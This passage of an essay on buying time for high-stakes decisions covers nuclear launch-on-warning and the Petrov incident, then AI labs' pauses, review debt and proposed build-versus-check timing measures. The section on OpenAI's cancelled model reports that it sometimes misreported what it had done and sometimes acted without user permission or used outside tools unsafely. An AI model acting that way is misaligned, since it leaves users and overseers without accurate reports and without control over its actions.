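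The Petrov incident supports waiting the few minutes it takes for independent evidence to arrive more strongly than it supports trusting human intuition. People often cite it as proof that a human must be in the loop, and it does show that a person can bring knowledge the machine lacks, since Petrov knew something about how wars start. However, he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, and another officer might have passed the warning on. His superiors might also have waited for the radar, and a machine programmed to require confirmation from a second kind of sensor would have waited too.

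Most proposals to lengthen the decision try to make it safe for a leader to wait:

- Leaders could give up plans to launch on warning alone and rely on submarines, which would probably survive an attack and could retaliate days later.
- The United States could scrap its land-based missiles, as the former defence secretary William Perry has argued. Their silos are fixed targets, so a president who believes a warning has to use them quickly or lose them.
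- Nuclear states could store warheads away from their missiles, so that nobody could launch within minutes.

Storing warheads separately gives the most time, but it is hard to verify, and in a crisis both sides might rush to put them back. Whichever side finished first would have a reason to strike, much as investors have a reason to sell before a trading halt.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to gain time through automation by building Perimeter, a partly automatic system intended to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that it made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. This is a serious argument that automating one step can give people longer to think about another. But leaders would also have to rely on the system to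 distinguish an attack from an earthquake or a failed communications line.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the table's terms, this is a mutual limit that requires each side to give up almost nothing, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It has some value as a first agreement between the two countries on the subject. But they did not agree to inspections or a minimum time for the decision. A president who had six minutes and an AI's summary of the satellite data would still comply fully. The agreement also doesn't cover warning systems, where the false alarm of 1983 began.

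### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was taking two pauses without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

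Under the second pause, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment, and finds it hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

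*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most progress presumably continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does.

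The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shorter end of a range that Amodei wants the law to require. Under either wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay to progress. All these figures depend on assumptions about how AI research will speed up, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as wide.

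The two-to-three-day figure is a fair objection to the claim that the training delay will hold back dangerous AI, but a weaker objection to the delay as a check. Anthropic gains six weeks to improve its security before it has a new model to protect, and loses perhaps a few days of progress. That is close to the kind of pause a company can take alone without falling far behind. Its value depends on what the security and alignment staff achieve by January. Because Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, the outside evaluators it has begun to admit will matter a good deal.

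How much further a company could go alone depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had written that an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If both statements are right, the American companies could not gain that much time even by pausing together, unless China also slowed down. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced technology to China while seeking an agreement with it on safety.

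Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which makes international agreement even more important. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. Both take the rivalry objection seriously, but they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether stopping first would persuade China to negotiate or give it time to catch up.

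### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI paused at a later stage, when it had a finished model. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help, but worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, which it wasn't always. It had also become worse about going ahead without the user's permission or using outside tools when that might be unsafe, which it sometimes did. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

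This is evidence that a company in a close race can cancel its own release. Researchers raised concerns and had test results to support them, and the company gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. The loss was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have cancelled if a rival had been about to take its customers, or if the successor had been a year away. Cancelling a release also protects only the public. A company can still use the model for its own research, which is the use that Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts.

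### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a measure that a company could adopt without slowing down. For every new generation of models, it would publish the time to build, which runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to review it. The team would have to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. Somebody outside the company would define the review before it begins so that it has a clear end, because trying to understand a model completely might take forever.

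Publishing these numbers reveals little about how a company's models work, so rivals gain almost nothing. The numbers could show whether checking is falling behind. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, engineers saw signs in May that they did not understand until July.

A company builds up what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt when it trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and its only review team needs 120 days for each. The team finishes reviewing the first four models 120, 150, 180 and 210 days after each is ready. By the end of the fourth review, the company has finished two more models.

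A second team would stop the delay from growing, although the company would still finish each model 30 days before reviewers finished with the previous one. Both versions of the company would publish the same two numbers, 90 and 120, so anyone who wanted to know about the debt would have to ask which findings were still open and how serious they were.

The time a company spends building and the time it spends checking don't measure safety. A short review can find the main danger that a long one misses. Checking doesn't have to take less time than building, and a company doesn't necessarily lose control when the two take equally long. A company can also manipulate both numbers, by counting building time from a late start or by defining the review too narrowly to include awkward questions. Publishing the checking time might even encourage haste, if customers and investors took a short review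 as a sign of a well-run company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate most of this. They would have an independent supervisor keep both clocks and the original logs, and publish any change in the counting rules. More importantly, each company would state in advance what must be complete before it takes the next step, such as particular tests or the review of a serious incident. The company would use that rule, not the ratio of the two numbers, to decide when to pause. It could publish the rule without waiting for its competitors, and would have to explain publicly any failure to follow it. The rule would become binding only after enough competitors had accepted the same obligation.
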